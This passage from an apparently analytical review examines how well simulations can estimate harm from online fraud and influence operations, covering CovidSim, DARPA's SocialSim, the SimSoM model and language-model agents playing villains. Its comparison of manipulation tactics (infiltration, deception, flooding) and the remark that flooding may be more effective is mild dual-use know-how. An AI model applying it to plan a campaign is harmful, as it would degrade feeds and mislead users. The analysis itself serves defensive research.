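| Amplification | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Share of variance from the three most influential inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Share from all 19 inputs, without interactions | just under 80% | about 90% |

The team describes the amplification as "300%", meaning that the relative uncertainty roughly tripled. The amplification was higher in scenario 1, despite far fewer deaths, because a small share of that scenario's runs had very bad outcomes.

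The most influential inputs were the effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before case isolation starts and the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The latent period mattered mainly at the beginning. Although the map was detailed, the geographical inputs had comparatively little effect on the estimated number of deaths. A misuse simulation could likewise gain little from copying a platform's network in detail if it guessed how users respond to a warning.

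The March report estimated 8,700 deaths for scenario 1. The new runs averaged almost double that, with a small chance of a toll five or six times as high. For scenario 2, a single run with the original parameter values reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. A minister who saw only that run would not have known that the model could also reach 50,000 deaths in under 200 days with the same policy.

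Even these wide distributions did not cover the recorded deaths well in either scenario. This does not prove that the model's structure is wrong, because the team fixed R0 and the policy triggers within each scenario, and those settings may also have been wrong.

### How the reruns compared with events

Rice and colleagues matched the recorded deaths well by starting the epidemic earlier and raising R0 to between 3.0 and 3.5. They acknowledge that changing other settings could also have fitted the data, which is another case of equifinality. They chose the start date and R0 after seeing the death data, so the match is calibration in Rykiel's sense and cannot count as validation.

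In Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, a spokesperson said the rerun confirmed that the March modelling was "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions". The evidence for reproducibility is good. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon published the files needed to recreate the tables in *CovidSim Report 9*, and an independent code-checking project certified them. But a program can produce the same wrong number every time, so this evidence doesn't show that the projections were correct.

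Ferguson lists where the March assumptions differed from what happened. Later estimates put R0 at about 2.8 to 3, above the highest value in the report. The epidemic was also further along than the team had thought, so suppression began later than in any of their scenarios, and the scenarios underestimated first-wave deaths. But they overestimated the peak number of patients in intensive care, partly because patients spent less time there than the team had assumed.

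The conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals held despite these errors. Predicted admissions are proportional to the assumed share of infections that need hospital treatment, so if that share had been a third as large, demand would still have been more than two and a half times capacity. A government can act on a poor estimate when every plausible value would lead to the same decision.

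The comparisons between policies need more care. With no data on infection rates by age, the modellers assumed that children caught the virus as easily as adults, and so probably overestimated the effect of closing schools. The ranking of policies also depended on the outcome measured. With an R0 of 2.4, adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy raised the reduction in peak bed demand from 67 per cent to as much as 81 per cent, but lowered the reduction in total deaths from about half to about 30 per cent. Rice and colleagues explain that the closures left more people without immunity, so a larger second wave followed when the measures ended.

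The government's advisers mainly validated models by comparing the results of independent groups. A simpler model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gave results close to CovidSim's. This made a programming mistake less likely, but the comparison could not show that care homes were missing, because every group had left them out.

### Conditional scenarios and forecasts

CovidSim's defenders reply that much of this criticism treats conditional scenarios as forecasts. A forecast predicts what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a conditional scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a policy starting on a given date and people complying with it. Ferguson writes that epidemic forecasts usually extend only a few weeks, because behaviour and policy change, and that scenarios should not count as formal predictions. The uncertainty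 study agrees that the March report never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months.

The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed no control measures and no change in behaviour. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, a news item from the British doctors' union, gives an actual UK toll of 230,000. Because of the estimate's assumptions, the difference does not show that the model was wrong, but it does not show that policy saved 280,000 lives either.

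The defence also makes the estimate harder to test. If the condition never comes true, the total can't be compared with actual deaths, so any test has to rely on its parts, such as the growth rate and the risk of death after infection. The suppression scenarios are easier to compare with events because their measures resembled those that Britain adopted. The March report also blurred the distinction between a conditional estimate and a forecast by saying "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths".

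People repeating a result can easily leave out the conditions it depends on. The summary of the public inquiry's report stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. The figure came from another Imperial model. Humpherson (2026), writing for Britain's statistics regulator, pointed out that the modellers had moved both the lockdown and the earlier voluntary measures forward by a week. The summary had therefore credited the lockdown alone with the effect of both. Connah (2026), replying for the inquiry, accepted that "established" was too definite.

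### What a misuse model could use instead

CovidSim's modellers used reported deaths up to 14 March, about 20 in Great Britain, to set the start of the epidemic. They based R0 on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan and the risk of death on data from Chinese cases, and checked the simulated contacts against surveys of who meets whom. Researchers have partial equivalents of most of these data for fraud, but fewer for influence operations.

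| Data for an epidemic model | Counterpart for fraud | Counterpart for influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Death counts | Confirmed losses in bank and police records | No comparable record of changed beliefs |
| Contact surveys | Logs of messages and calls | Platform records of who saw which posts |
| Early growth elsewhere | Spread of the same scam in another country | Spread of an earlier campaign, if investigators found it |
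| Random infection surveys | Surveys asking a random sample about losses | Repeated opinion surveys linked to exposure |
| Measured effects of interventions | Randomised trials of payment warnings | Randomised trials of labels or changes to feeds |

Britain's random infection surveys began only several weeks into the first lockdown. They were especially valuable because they found people who had never sought a test, which let modellers estimate how many infections the official counts had missed. A fraud survey can likewise find victims who never went to the police, but it will miss those who still don't know about the fraud. For an influence operation, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a case, since seeing a false post, believing it and voting differently because of it are separate outcomes.

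Trials of warnings and labels are the closest counterpart to data on social distancing, the input that contributed much of CovidSim's uncertainty. In a simulation with language-model agents, the language model determines how agents respond to a warning, and their response may change with the wording of the prompt. Without a trial on real users, the modeller has no measured range for that response.

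## DARPA's SocialSim and the forecasting of unseen social media activity

SocialSim, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), required its teams to forecast what social media users would do over several weeks without seeing the records for those weeks. These forecasts could be checked against what happened, unlike CovidSim's estimate of 510,000 deaths.

According to DARPA's *SocialSim* web page, the US government relied on small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread online, and nobody knew how accurate this speculation was. DARPA wanted "high-fidelity" simulations, meaning accurate and at scale, to help analyse adversaries' disinformation campaigns and get information to people after disasters. Top-down simulations, which model a population as a whole, could handle large numbers of people but could be inaccurate when those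 people differed in important ways. Bottom-up simulations, such as agent-based models, could represent these differences but were hard to run for large populations.

In *Modeling information diffusion in social media*, Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues (2023) look back on more than four years in the programme. Their largest dataset, with 16.6 million Twitter actions by 1.1 million users, covers the Venezuelan crisis of 2019, when Juan Guaidó and Nicolás Maduro both claimed the presidency. Other datasets cover Chinese infrastructure projects in Pakistan and East Africa, and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation targeted by a disinformation campaign.

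A forecast was a list of events, each with a user, a message, an action and a time. For Venezuela, the training data ended on 21 February 2019 and the test period ran from the next day to 1 April. DARPA held such tests twice a year. They come close to testing predictive validity, although the events had already happened and the teams simply had not seen the data. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote the scoring measures, which cover individual users (such as whether a person will pass on a message), communities, and the whole population (such as the total number of messages).

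Some of the data the teams had to match were estimates. For the Venezuelan and Chinese datasets, experts labelled a small share of the posts by topic, and a language model trained on those labels labelled the rest. Twitter's data link every retweet only to the original post, so researchers had to use lists of followers to reconstruct who had passed it on to whom.

### Agents that repeat their users' habits

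The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California built bottom-up entries. For an early challenge, Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues simulated a month on GitHub, a site where programmers share code in project folders called repositories (*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem*, 2019). About 3 million agents took 30 million actions on 6 million repositories. The team compared six models, including a replay baseline that copied the most recent two weeks of activity and gave it new dates.

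The most successful agents overall were very simple. Each represented one user and had a rate of activity and probabilities for each action and repository, which the team calculated from that user's past and kept constant. Blythe and colleagues attribute the agents' success to having a separate profile for each user and to people on GitHub changing their habits slowly. A more elaborate model, which learned general rules across users, did worse on most measures of repositories.

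No model won on every measure. *The DARPA SocialSim Challenge* (Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the challenge, gives some of the scores. The replay had the smallest error of all six models in predicting the number of people contributing to a repository each day, 10.1 compared with 13.9 to 16.1 for the agents that followed habits. But it explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the number of problem reports and related events per repository, while those agents explained about 75 per cent.

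The team also tried smaller simulations, with tens or hundreds of thousands of agents, but the results were inconsistent and often misleading. Small language-model simulations could have the same problem, and full-size ones would be very expensive. The GitHub simulation took about 20 minutes on one computer, while a language model would need at least 30 million calls to generate the same actions.

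*Large-scale agent-based simulations of online social networks* (Murić, Tregubov and colleagues, 2022) describes the institute's entry for a later challenge, on how news of software vulnerabilities and malware spread across Twitter, Reddit and GitHub. It covered six weeks and about 200,000 users. An agent becomes active on its own schedule or when an outside trigger activates it. The program then collects the posts the agent could see, which on Twitter and Reddit are at most two days old. A trained classifier estimates the probability that the user would react to each post, and the agent acts on the post with the highest probability. A language-model agent follows much the same cycle, with the language model in place of the classifier.

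The data showed which posts users had answered or shared, but not which ones they had seen and ignored, so the team had to train the classifier without confirmed examples of people choosing not to react. The same gap would affect a fraud model, because the success rate of a fraudulent message is the number of victims divided by the number of people who saw it.

This entry did better than all others in the challenge across a broad range of measures. When predicting how closely sharing on one platform followed sharing on another, its best version had an error of 0.09, compared with 0.17 for agents that used simple frequencies and 0.53 for a replay. But Murić and colleagues had shuffled the order of events in the replay, which made it easy to beat on measures that depend on timing. Even so, the shuffled replay predicted surges of activity better than every agent model on two of five measures.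 Adding surges copied from the training data to the simple agents made them worse on four of the five. Murić and colleagues concluded that surges are hard to predict without signals from outside the platforms.

### From individual users to hourly totals

Iamnitchi's team also started with individuals, using neural networks to predict which user would act on which information in which hour. In the Venezuelan and Pakistani data, more than three quarters of users had an average weekly activity of zero, and models trained on such sparse records predicted far too little activity. In the East African data, at least 60 per cent of the Twitter users active in the test period, and at least 90 per cent of those on YouTube, were absent from the training data, so the models had no history from which to predict their behaviour. Language-model agents with personas taken from last month's users would also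 leave out newcomers.

The team's final system was top-down machine learning and not an agent-based model. It worked in three steps:

1. Separate models for each topic and platform forecast the hourly number of posts, returning users and new users, in some versions with the help of news databases.
2. A second component distributed the posts among conversations and determined which post responded to which.
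3. A third component assigned users to the posts.

At first the third component relied on who had interacted with whom, but at least three quarters of the pairs who interacted at all did so only once in about two months. So the team switched to assigning users roles, placing those whose retweets tended to attract further retweets where a conversation branched and the others at the ends. This improved the network scores, but the team had to give up predicting particular relationships.

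Iamnitchi and colleagues chose the top-down approach partly because they thought agent-based models scaled poorly. The GitHub simulation weakens that argument for simple agents, but predicting individuals is difficult at any scale.

Totals are easier to predict than the behaviour of individual users. Suppose each of 100,000 users independently has a 1 per cent chance of posting on a given day. The expected total is 1,000 posts, with a standard deviation of only about 31. The best forecast for any single user is that they won't post, which is right 99 per cent of the time but never identifies anyone who does. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. A program that picks the right user for each reply half the time will get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

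But real users don't act independently. Adding up many users cancels out their individual differences but not the effects of an event that affects them all. If a call for protests triples everyone's chance of posting, the expected total triples too.

The team measured its progress as a gain over the replay baseline:

gain = 1 − (model's error / replay's error)

In the East African data, two families of models achieved gains of 36 to 46 per cent for the volume of activity, but only 15 to 30 per cent for the structure of the network. These are relative figures, so a model with a large gain can still have a large error. In the Venezuelan and Pakistani data, the best method's average error for a topic's total volume ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, depending on the platform and dataset. On Venezuelan YouTube the best method was the replay itself. The team concludes that total activity is predictable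 "with high accuracy" one or two weeks ahead, which seems generous given these errors. (Topics with few posts can inflate an average of percentage errors, so the popular topics may have done better.)

### When the total is wrong, the network suffers

The team also tested how much errors in volume affected the predicted network. They ran the same network model twice on the East African Twitter topics, once with the true number of actions and once with a predicted number, and measured how far the distribution of interactions received per user was from the real one. Lower values in the table mean a closer match.

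| Topic | Replay | Model with predicted volume | Model with true volume | Does the model beat the replay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.58 | With either volume |
| Environmentalism | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 | With either volume |
| Mistreatment | 1.50 | 2.61 | 0.93 | Only with the true volume |
| Debt | 1.29 | 2.56 | 0.72 | Only with the true volume |
| Travel | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.93 | Only with the true volume |
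| Covid assistance | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | Only with the true volume |
| Prejudice | 0.50 | 2.81 | 2.64 | No |
| Infrastructure | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.22 | No |
| Average (calculated from the rows above) | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.05 | No |

The model beats the replay on 6 of the 8 topics when given the true volume, but on only 2 when it uses the predicted volume. (The article's text gives the first result as 8 out of 10, but its published table lists only these eight topics.) A real forecaster would never have the true volume, so the second result is the relevant one. The first helps identify the source of the error, and for most topics much of the error came from the predicted volume.

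Even with the true volume, the model's average is slightly worse than the replay's, mainly because it failed badly on prejudice. Counting only the wins would miss this, and for a risk estimate one very bad failure may matter more than several small improvements.

### How a flat forecast can win

An average error can also hide what matters most about a campaign. Suppose a topic receives 100 posts a day for ten days, except on day six, when it receives 1,000. One forecaster predicts 100 posts every day, and another predicts 190. A third predicts a surge of the right size but puts it on day seven.

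| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Error in the ten-day total | Predicts a surge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every day | 90 | 285 | 47% | No |
| 190 every day | 162 | 270 | 0% | No |
| Surge one day late | 180 | 402 | 0% | Yes |

The third forecast has the largest daily error because its mistake counts twice, once for the surge it missed on day six and again for the one it wrongly predicted on day seven. With a flat forecast, the missed surge counts only once. Root mean squared error gives large misses more weight, but a flat forecast still scores better here. Comparing totals doesn't help either, because the second forecast matches the actual total exactly without predicting any surge.

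In real data too, for a Venezuelan topic linking Maduro to drug trafficking, a simple statistical model produced a nearly flat forecast, yet its average errors were slightly smaller than those of a machine-learning model that caught a spike. Iamnitchi and colleagues suggest measures that detect surges directly, or that stretch the time axis so that a predicted peak can match a real one slightly earlier or later.

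Surges matter for risk because harm and the capacity to prevent it both depend on timing. In the invented example, more than half of all posts appear on day six. Suppose the posts are fraudulent and the platform's moderators can check 300 a day. From either flat forecast, the platform would conclude that its moderators could cope, but 700 posts would go unchecked on day six. A forecast that placed the surge a day late would at least have given the platform reason to have extra staff ready that week.

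Surges often begin with events outside the platform, such as a call for protests. The team found that models without news data often predicted flat activity. With news from the previous three days, their models could generally predict surges one day ahead, but forecasts for the next 21 days based on the previous 21 days of news were almost flat. An election authority planning weeks ahead would not yet have the news it needs. It could still ask how far a false story would spread if it appeared on the eve of the vote, but SocialSim's forecasting tests did not check answers to conditional questions like this.

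### Artificial worlds with known rules

Forecasting activity is also a different task from predicting what a countermeasure would have changed. The top-down system learned the effects of each platform's ranking algorithm only implicitly, from past activity, so it has no separate component that a modeller could change to test a new algorithm. Iamnitchi and colleagues suggest using their simulators to test measures such as blocking accounts or links, but leave this to future research. Researchers can't check predictions about untried measures against records of real activity, because those records contain only what happened under the measures in force at the time.

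Ground Truth, a sister programme of SocialSim, got around this by having researchers study artificial societies. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports its results. Four teams built simulated worlds of urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Separate research teams, who didn't know the rules, could collect data and run experiments in these worlds. They had to explain what caused what, predict outcomes, and prescribe actions that would achieve a given goal. Because the builders knew the rules and could run the world again under a different policy, they could check all three kinds of answer.

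The researchers explained the world by drawing a diagram of its variables and the causal links between them, which was compared with the builders' own diagram. Two teams completed the whole programme. Depending on the case, 50 to 100 per cent of the variables they proposed were real, but they never found more than 62 per cent of the real variables. They found at most 27 per cent of the real causal links, and in every case more than half of the links they proposed were false.

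Some teams still made good predictions. In the last round on financial governance, the Johns Hopkins team found only 15 per cent of the causal links, but 75 per cent of its predictions fell within the acceptable range. Like Troitzsch's school model, this shows that good predictions are weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism.

The opposite also happened in the second round on urban life, where only 4 per cent of the same team's predictions were acceptable but all of its prescriptions were. This fits the idea that a comparative claim can be right when an absolute estimate is wrong, but it is only suggestive, because the questions in the two tests were different and prescriptions may have been easier to get right.

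Across the programme, Naugle and colleagues found that causal understanding by itself accounted for just 1 per cent of the variance in prediction scores and 9 per cent for prescriptions. It would be a mistake to conclude that understanding causes is useless for choosing policies. The teams said that their methods for prediction and prescription largely ignored what they had learned about causes, and they may also have learned too little to benefit. When the analysis combined causal understanding with features of the simulated worlds, it accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in prescription scores. But there were only 18 such scores, from two teams, three worlds and three rounds, which is very few for an analysis with several factors. (A fault in the conflict simulation prevented the organisers from scoring its predictions and prescriptions.)

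More data did not clearly help either. A third team, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, first analysed the data the other two had collected, then all the data the simulations had produced. With the full data, its explanations improved or stayed the same for disaster response and geopolitical conflict, but got worse for financial governance.

Researchers who know a simulation's rules can also check whether a stable result is correct. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* uses a game about contributing to a shared fund to examine how rankings of behavioural rules change across 268 configurations of four language models. A ranking is stable if some of the configurations produce the same ranking as all of them together, but all 268 could share the same error. Fraud researchers could check their methods of analysis by building an artificial platform in which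 a payment warning halves losses and an account ban reduces them by a tenth. They would then know that a method was wrong if it ranked the ban above the warning, even if it did so every time.

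## SimSoM, a rule-based model of manipulated social media

SocialSim's teams tried to forecast activity, while *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares manipulation tactics by how much they fill people's feeds with poor content. Its agent-based model, SimSoM, contains no language model and no profiles of individual users. Every ordinary user follows the same few rules, so a reader can work out why one tactic does more harm than another and which assumptions would have to be wrong for the ranking to change.

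### How a message spreads

The model starts with a network of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts, each following about 180 others. The researchers add about 500 inauthentic accounts, which someone controls to spread low-quality content. Each user's feed holds the 15 most recent distinct messages that the accounts they follow have posted or shared. At each step, an active user either posts a new message or reshares one from the feed, with equal probability, and the message then enters the feeds of that user's followers.

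Every message has a quality and an appeal, both between 0 and 1. Quality stands for properties such as accuracy and originality, and appeal for how tempting the message is to share. A user who reshares picks message m with probability

P(m) = aₘeₘrₘ / Σⱼ aⱼeⱼrⱼ

where a is the appeal, e is the number of times the user's friends have shared the message, r is its recency, and the sum covers the whole feed. Suppose a feed held only two messages of the same age. Three friends have shared the first, which has an appeal of 1/6, the average for ordinary users' messages. One friend has shared the second, which has the maximum appeal of 1. Their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the user picks the second message two times out of three. Quality is absent from the formula, which means that users never reject a message for being poor.

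### Three tactics and one measure of harm

Truong and colleagues vary three settings:

- Infiltration (γ) is the probability that a given ordinary user follows a given inauthentic account. They tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1.
- Deception (φ) is the probability that an inauthentic message has the maximum appeal. Otherwise its appeal comes from the same distribution as everyone else's. They tried the full range from 0 to 1.
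- Flooding (θ) is the number of times an inauthentic account shares a message, which makes the message look popular. They tried values from 1 to 64.

With 500 inauthentic accounts, an infiltration of 0.1 means that the average user follows 50 of them alongside 180 ordinary accounts. At the default of 0.01, the average user follows five inauthentic accounts, and more than 99 per cent of users follow at least one.

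The measure of harm is the average quality of all messages in ordinary users' feeds once that average has settled, divided by the same average in a simulation without inauthentic accounts. Inauthentic messages always have a quality of zero. If they hold a share s of the places in the feeds, then

relative quality = (1 − s) × (q₁ / q₀)

where q₁ and q₀ are the average quality of ordinary users' messages in the feeds with and without manipulation. In SimSoM a message's quality has no bearing on its appeal or its spread, so both averages are about 0.9 and relative quality is simply 1 − s. A relative quality of 50 per cent therefore means that inauthentic messages hold half the places. It says nothing about whether anyone believed them.

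### What did the most damage

Truong and colleagues ran ten simulations for each combination of settings. The table gives the results at the top of each range.

| Tactic | Infiltration | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 0.1 | below 50% |
| Flooding alone | 0.01 | below 70% |
| Deception alone | 0.01 | about 70% |
| Flooding and deception | 0.01 | below 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 0.1 | 40% |
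| Infiltration and deception | 0.1 | 40% |
| All three | 0.1 | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage. Flooding and deception added to the damage, but when infiltration was low, combining them did little more than using either alone. The figures aren't enough to tell whether flooding or deception did more damage.

The researchers also had inauthentic accounts target particular kinds of followers. Targeting liberals, conservatives, frequent sharers of misinformation or users with many followers did less damage, on average across all users, than being followed at random, because the poor content piled up in the targets' feeds and left others relatively free of it. The targeted users were worse off, though, and a fraudster who needs only a few hundred vulnerable victims doesn't care about the average feed.

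### Where the inputs came from

SimSoM uses more real data than its simplicity suggests, but the data cover ordinary users much better than they cover manipulation.

| Taken from data | Fitted | Assumed or varied |
|---|---|---|
| Follower network, from Twitter users who shared news links in June 2017 | Distribution of quality, from reliability ratings of the news sites linked in 110,224 tweets | Quality and appeal are independent |
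| Feed length, from about 10 million scrolling sessions on Tumblr | Distribution of appeal, chosen so that a few messages go viral and most do not | One inauthentic account for every 20 ordinary ones, from a rough estimate of bots on Twitter |
| Equal chance of posting and resharing, from English-language tweets | | Inauthentic messages have no quality |
| Loss of recency, from engagement with online news | | Infiltration, deception and flooding |

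Every user in the network had shared at least ten news links, including at least one to a low-quality source, and the researchers kept only a densely connected core of these users, so the network is not a cross-section of Twitter.

The evidence for independence is indirect. In the supplement to an earlier version of the article, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) report a weak correlation of −0.13 between the rating of a linked news site and the number of retweets. But retweets also depend on who posted the message and how many people saw it, and the researchers acknowledge that no data could serve as a proxy for appeal. In the same supplement, they show that average quality is robust to changes in feed length and posting rate. Those simulations contained no inauthentic accounts, so they do not test whether the ranking of tactics is robust.

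### Patterns the model can match

The researchers chose the appeal distribution to fit real reshare counts, so that fit is calibration. Their main comparison with outside evidence is about virality. Earlier studies of fact-checked claims on Twitter found that false claims tend to set off longer chains of retweets than true ones. SimSoM produces this pattern when infiltration or deception is high enough.

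The researchers knew this pattern beforehand, and the model can also produce a contrasting one. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes a predecessor of SimSoM in which low infiltration and deception made true and false content equally popular, as some other data had suggested, while higher values made false content more popular. Since the model can match either finding with a change of settings, matching one gives it little support. A still earlier model had seemed to explain equal popularity through limited attention alone, but its makers found an error in the analysis and retracted the paper. The corrected model could not produce equal popularity without bots.

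None of these patterns was held out in Rykiel's sense. The concentration of exposure could serve as a test. In the Russian operation of 2016, most of the content reached only a tiny share of users, whereas SimSoM's default puts inauthentic accounts in almost everyone's feed. View counts, which platforms rarely release, could test another of the model's predictions. Truong and colleagues find that when reshares of a message grow tenfold, the number of users who see it grows about sixfold for inauthentic messages and not quite fourfold for ordinary ones.

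### When a ranking survives wrong parameters

Suppose a model predicts a loss of quality L_A for tactic A and a smaller loss L_B for tactic B. Let c be an error that affects both tactics equally, and let k_A and k_B be errors specific to each. The real losses are then c·k_A·L_A and c·k_B·L_B, and the model has the order right as long as

k_A / k_B > L_B / L_A

An error that multiplies every tactic's losses by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. In SimSoM, the losses are about 50 per cent for infiltration and 30 per cent for each of the other tactics. If the real losses were 5 and 3 per cent, the model's estimates would be ten times too high, but its ranking would still be correct. The ranking would be wrong if the model overstated infiltration by a factor of more than about 1.7 relative to the other tactics. Anyone defending the ranking therefore has to look for errors that inflate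 one tactic's losses more than another's.

The predecessor model, by Lou and colleagues, provides a partial test of the finding that infiltration does more damage than deception. Infiltration was still more damaging in that model, where the quality of an ordinary user's message was equal to its appeal. Lou and colleagues also reported a sharp drop in quality once infiltration reached 1 per cent, but this threshold did not hold in SimSoM. In their artificial network, each person followed three people, and with 1,000 bots, 1 per cent infiltration meant following ten bots as well. In SimSoM, the same percentage means five inauthentic accounts among 185, and quality stays near 70 per cent even with maximum deception.

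The finding about influential users was less stable. In SimSoM's predecessor, targeting them was slightly more harmful than random following when infiltration was low, especially if users mostly reshared, and less harmful only when infiltration exceeded about 1 per cent. SimSoM's result comes from simulations with 10 per cent infiltration, so an operator with few followers may still gain from reaching influential users.

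A link between quality and appeal among ordinary users' messages would have a limited effect on these results. Users choose by appeal, so inauthentic messages would hold the same share of places in feeds, and only the ratio q₁/q₀ would change. If better messages were more appealing, q₀ would lie between 0.9 and 1, and manipulation could at worst bring their average quality back to about 0.9. Deception's 70 per cent might then become 63 per cent, still well above infiltration's figure. If worse messages were more appealing, the ranking could reverse only if resharing alone had already lowered the average quality of ordinary messages in the feeds from 0.9 to below about 0.64.

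The relation between a message's quality and its appeal matters much more for inauthentic messages. Even with deception set to zero, a worthless message in SimSoM is on average as appealing as a genuine one. If people usually ignore worthless messages, infiltration alone would do far less damage than the model indicates, and it would need deception to be effective. That error would affect the estimate for infiltration much more than the one for deception, so it could overturn the ranking of the two tactics.

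A different representation of flooding could also change how it compares with other tactics. A feed in SimSoM contains no duplicates, so sharing a message 64 times raises its apparent popularity without taking up more places in the feed. Real flooders can also post many different messages. If a user followed 180 ordinary accounts and five inauthentic ones, and each inauthentic account posted 64 different messages for every one from an ordinary account, 64 per cent of the messages the user received would be inauthentic (320 of every 500). With 50 inauthentic accounts posting at the normal rate, the share would be 22 per cent. This count ignores resharing, but it suggests that flooding could be more effective than getting users to follow more inauthentic accounts.

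Even a correct ranking of tactics wouldn't show which countermeasures are best. Truong and colleagues recommend making infiltration harder, which is sensible if platforms can do so at reasonable cost. But they compare the three tactics at the ends of their ranges, and nobody has shown that an infiltration of 0.1 is as easy to achieve as 64-fold flooding.

### Extensions to takedowns and bans

Two later studies replaced some of SimSoM's assumptions with data. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the reports that platforms file under the EU's Digital Services Act to estimate how long illegal content stays online before removal. The average ranged from about 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube. The study also replaced the assumption that all users are equally active with a distribution in which a few users post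 a great deal. In the model, removal within nine hours on average cut illegal content by 95 per cent or more, and removal within a day cut the number of users who saw it by about 60 per cent. Delays beyond 46 days made removal almost useless.

Faster removal was always expected to work better, so the new information is in the thresholds. These are harder to trust because Truong, Kim and colleagues, lacking data, assumed that illegal content is as appealing as legal content. They point out that the model may underestimate the effect of delay if illegal content is more engaging, or overestimate it if illegal content is less engaging.

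In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) criticise existing simulators for using stylised parameters. They fitted SimSoM to about 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about Covid vaccines. In their version, users differ in activity and in the quality of what they post, accounts with more followers post more appealing content, and the appeal of poor content varies more widely. The simulation matched the balance of posts and reshares well, but its typical user was three times as active as in the data, and the first reshare of a post came after about five hours, compared with six minutes in the data.

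They then used four methods to pick the five worst spreaders of low-quality content, and compared two ways of estimating the effect of a ban. The usual way is to delete the accounts' later activity from a finished record. The alternative is to ban them during the simulation and let it continue. The table shows the reduction in the daily share of low-quality content under each, in percentage points.

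| Method of choosing accounts | Deleted from the record | Banned during the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of recent influence | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Trained classifier | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Count of low-quality reshares | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to other accounts' resharing | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the best accounts gone, the remaining users reshared other low-quality sources, which cancelled about a fifth of the first method's expected benefit. The large gap between the two good methods and the two poor ones remained. The top two methods switched places, though the difference between them may be due to chance.

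To check the model, Verdolotti and colleagues removed top-ranked users one at a time from both the real and the simulated records, and low-quality resharing declined at similar rates. The model was not calibrated directly to match these declines, so the similarity is better evidence than a match to a total it was fitted to. But the real data come from the same dataset used for calibration. Deleting users from a record also isn't the same as banning them, so the study's main finding, about how users compensate after a ban, remains untested. Verdolotti and colleagues caution against assuming that the effects would be the same size in other settings.

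### Simple rules and behavioural detail

SimSoM's simplicity made most of this scrutiny possible. Anyone can see that quality plays no part in sharing, or that duplicates take up no space, and ask how that affects the results. The researchers could also rewire the network to find out which of its features mattered. They found that manipulation did more damage in networks with a few very popular accounts, while separating users into political camps made no significant difference. If a language model chose what to share, nobody could see directly how much weight it gave to quality.

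SimSoM leaves out many features of real social media. Its users never unfollow anyone and see nothing recommended from outside their network. Each further share by a friend adds the same amount to a message's weight, whereas real people may accept some harmful ideas only after encountering them from several sources. Truong and colleagues mention language models as a way to make the agents more realistic. But more detail requires more calibration, and Verdolotti and colleagues needed eight parameters just to model how active users are. By the test above, a detail is worth adding if it is likely to affect one tactic or countermeasure more than another.

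SimSoM does not model how offenders adapt. Its inauthentic accounts keep the same tactics throughout a simulation, and in the 2026 extension nobody replaces a banned account. Real operators can open new accounts, or post in greater volume when followers become harder to win. Bans may therefore achieve even less than the lower figures in the table.

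## Whether language-model agents behave like real offenders and victims

Unlike the agents in SimSoM, language-model agents can change their tactics and judge what they share, but this improves a simulation only if they choose roughly as people would. Researchers have tested this on agents in isolation. The evidence is much better for targets than for offenders.

### Fictional villains as a test of offenders

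Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well language models play characters from fiction. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has four moral levels:

1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
2. Flawed but good characters, who mean well but may use questionable methods.
3. Egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
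4. Villains, who actively try to harm others.

The test set contains 200 characters from each level. The model receives a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor, and continues the story. Another language model then looks for speech, thoughts or actions that don't fit the character and rates the severity of each lapse from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

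where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the worst single lapse and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two lapses of severity 4 in ten turns scores 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1.

The average across models was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall is between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, which is a problem for fraud simulations because many fraudsters presumably want the money and don't care either way about the victim. But the whole difference between paragons and villains is fairly small, equivalent to about one extra lapse of the lowest severity per character.

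Hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) villains had among the highest average penalties of all villains. Yi and colleagues conclude that models perform worst on traits that safety training discourages. The evidence is mixed, because loyal villains had an even higher penalty (3.74), and loyal paragons (3.43) did worse than cruel villains (3.33). Each character has several traits, so these averages can't isolate the effect of any one trait.

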